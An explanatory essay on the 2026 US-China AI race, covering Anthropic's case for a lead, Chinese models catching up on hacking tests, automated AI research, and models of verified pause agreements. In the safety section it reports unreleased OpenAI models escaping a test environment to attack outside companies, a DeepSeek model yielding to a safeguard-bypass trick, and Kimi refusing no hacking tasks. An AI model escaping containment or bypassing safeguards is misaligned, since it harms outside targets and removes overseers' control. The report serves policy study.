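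Chinese criticism grew in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". The Foreign Ministry called this fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). A Global Times article carried by People's Daily, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), attributed his warning to Anthropic's fear of competition.

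Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but the new paper says 2028. He also doubts Anthropic's claim that a government could put a new military ability into the field "in weeks, not years". He cites three OpenAI engineers who built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. If such a small team had to reorganise itself, an army would probably need much longer.

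A reader replied that Ding hadn't taken seriously the possibility of AI improving itself. The objection is fair, because earlier technologies such as electricity couldn't help engineers design their successors the way AI can. But an army would still have to train people and change its procedures to use it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter aggression, but it might also frighten Beijing into acting before the gap grows.

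### What happened in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was an early test of withholding a model. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, it can find more than ten thousand flaws in supposedly secure networks. In April, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. One partner, the team behind the Firefox browser, used this head start to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as it had in an average month of 2025.

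Chinese models then caught up in stages:

- **June:** Security researchers said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding but trailed in other areas, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026).
- **July:** Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in the joint British and American hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, as Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.
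- **December:** Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June, on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so it matched Mythos 5 on this test within about four or five months. IFP had forecast that Chinese organisations would be able to widely use a Mythos-level model by the end of 2026. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability of freely available models had risen. Mythos 5 wasn't Anthropic's best model, and neither model completed the hardest simulated network.

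Restricting access therefore gained months rather than years. It should also have made Mythos 5 hard to distil, which suggests that Moonshot succeeded using its own methods or answers from weaker models.

The evidence that AI research is speeding up is more mixed. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and its engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. But research also involves choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. If coding takes up a share s of research time and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

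1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

If half the work of research becomes eight times as fast (s = 0.5, k = 8), research as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even that may be too high, since writing eight times as much code isn't the same as doing eight times as much useful work.

AI is also starting to do more than coding. In one safety research project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic's own tests show faster progress since the Mythos models, but IFP found no speed-up in Epoch AI's independent tests as of August.

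Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated also vary. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a simple forecast by the research group METR, AI does over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that such self-improvement is "not inevitable".

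Chinese laboratories are automating research too. Clark, who also writes the Import AI newsletter, described AscendGYM, a Chinese test that makes it easier to use AI to write fast low-level programs for Huawei's chips. If it works, AI will help Chinese companies get more performance from the chips they have.

By most measures, China's lag shrank or stayed about the same in 2026, though it should have grown if American laboratories were already pulling away. But the speed-up that Amodei describes had only just begun, and Chinese companies could rent American chips for most of the year. American laboratories' unreleased models could also be further ahead than their public ones. The lag in 2027 will be a better test, because Chinese companies will have less rented compute and more research will be automated.

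### Safety with a rival close behind

Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. Some Chinese researchers feel this pressure too. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in September that holding back would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Liu also said he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, so an American lead that Anthropic considers safe gives him a reason to hurry.

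Chinese safety work looks weaker. Anthropic cites a count from last year in which only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. In a CAISI test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of AISI's hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Because Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, China's lag is also roughly how long defenders have before anyone can use a similar model without safeguards.

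A longer American lead wouldn't necessarily make American companies more careful, since they also race one another. In July, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked outside companies, even though the best Chinese models were months behind. Ding cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues on races in which developers can't see one another's progress. In the paper's model, adding rivals makes the outcome more dangerous when the technology is weak, but safer when it is more capable.

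China's short lag makes it harder for the United States to slow down. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking Washington to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. The United States can't get that much time from a lead of a few months unless China also slows down or takes longer to catch up than its lag suggests.

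Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows why catching up might take longer. The follower gains ability from its own research and from what it learns from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, the time to catch up is

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is the ratio of that learning to the follower's own research at the start. With δ = 0.13 and u = 3.9, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up.

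The 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan worked out that for it to hold, the follower would have to get about 80% of its early progress from the leader. If China depends less on American models than that, a pause would use up the lead sooner.

In Gan's fuller model, the catch-up time also falls as compute grows. A follower that secretly resumed work two years into a joint pause would need only 5.7 months to catch up, so inspectors would have less time to notice. With Gan's illustrative costs, both countries can gain from keeping the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, a good reason to develop cheaper ways to verify what data centres are doing.

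NIPP (2026), a sceptic of AI arms control, argues that China would benefit from slowing others down while speeding up itself. This is a serious objection to a pause that nobody can verify. But if American models account for much of China's progress, an American slowdown would slow China as well.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a full pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. It instead proposes legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself, cooperation with China on safety, and continued chip controls. The controls would give American companies more room to slow down. But Ding warns that tightening them will make cooperation harder, particularly if an agreement requires China to accept monitoring devices on its chips.
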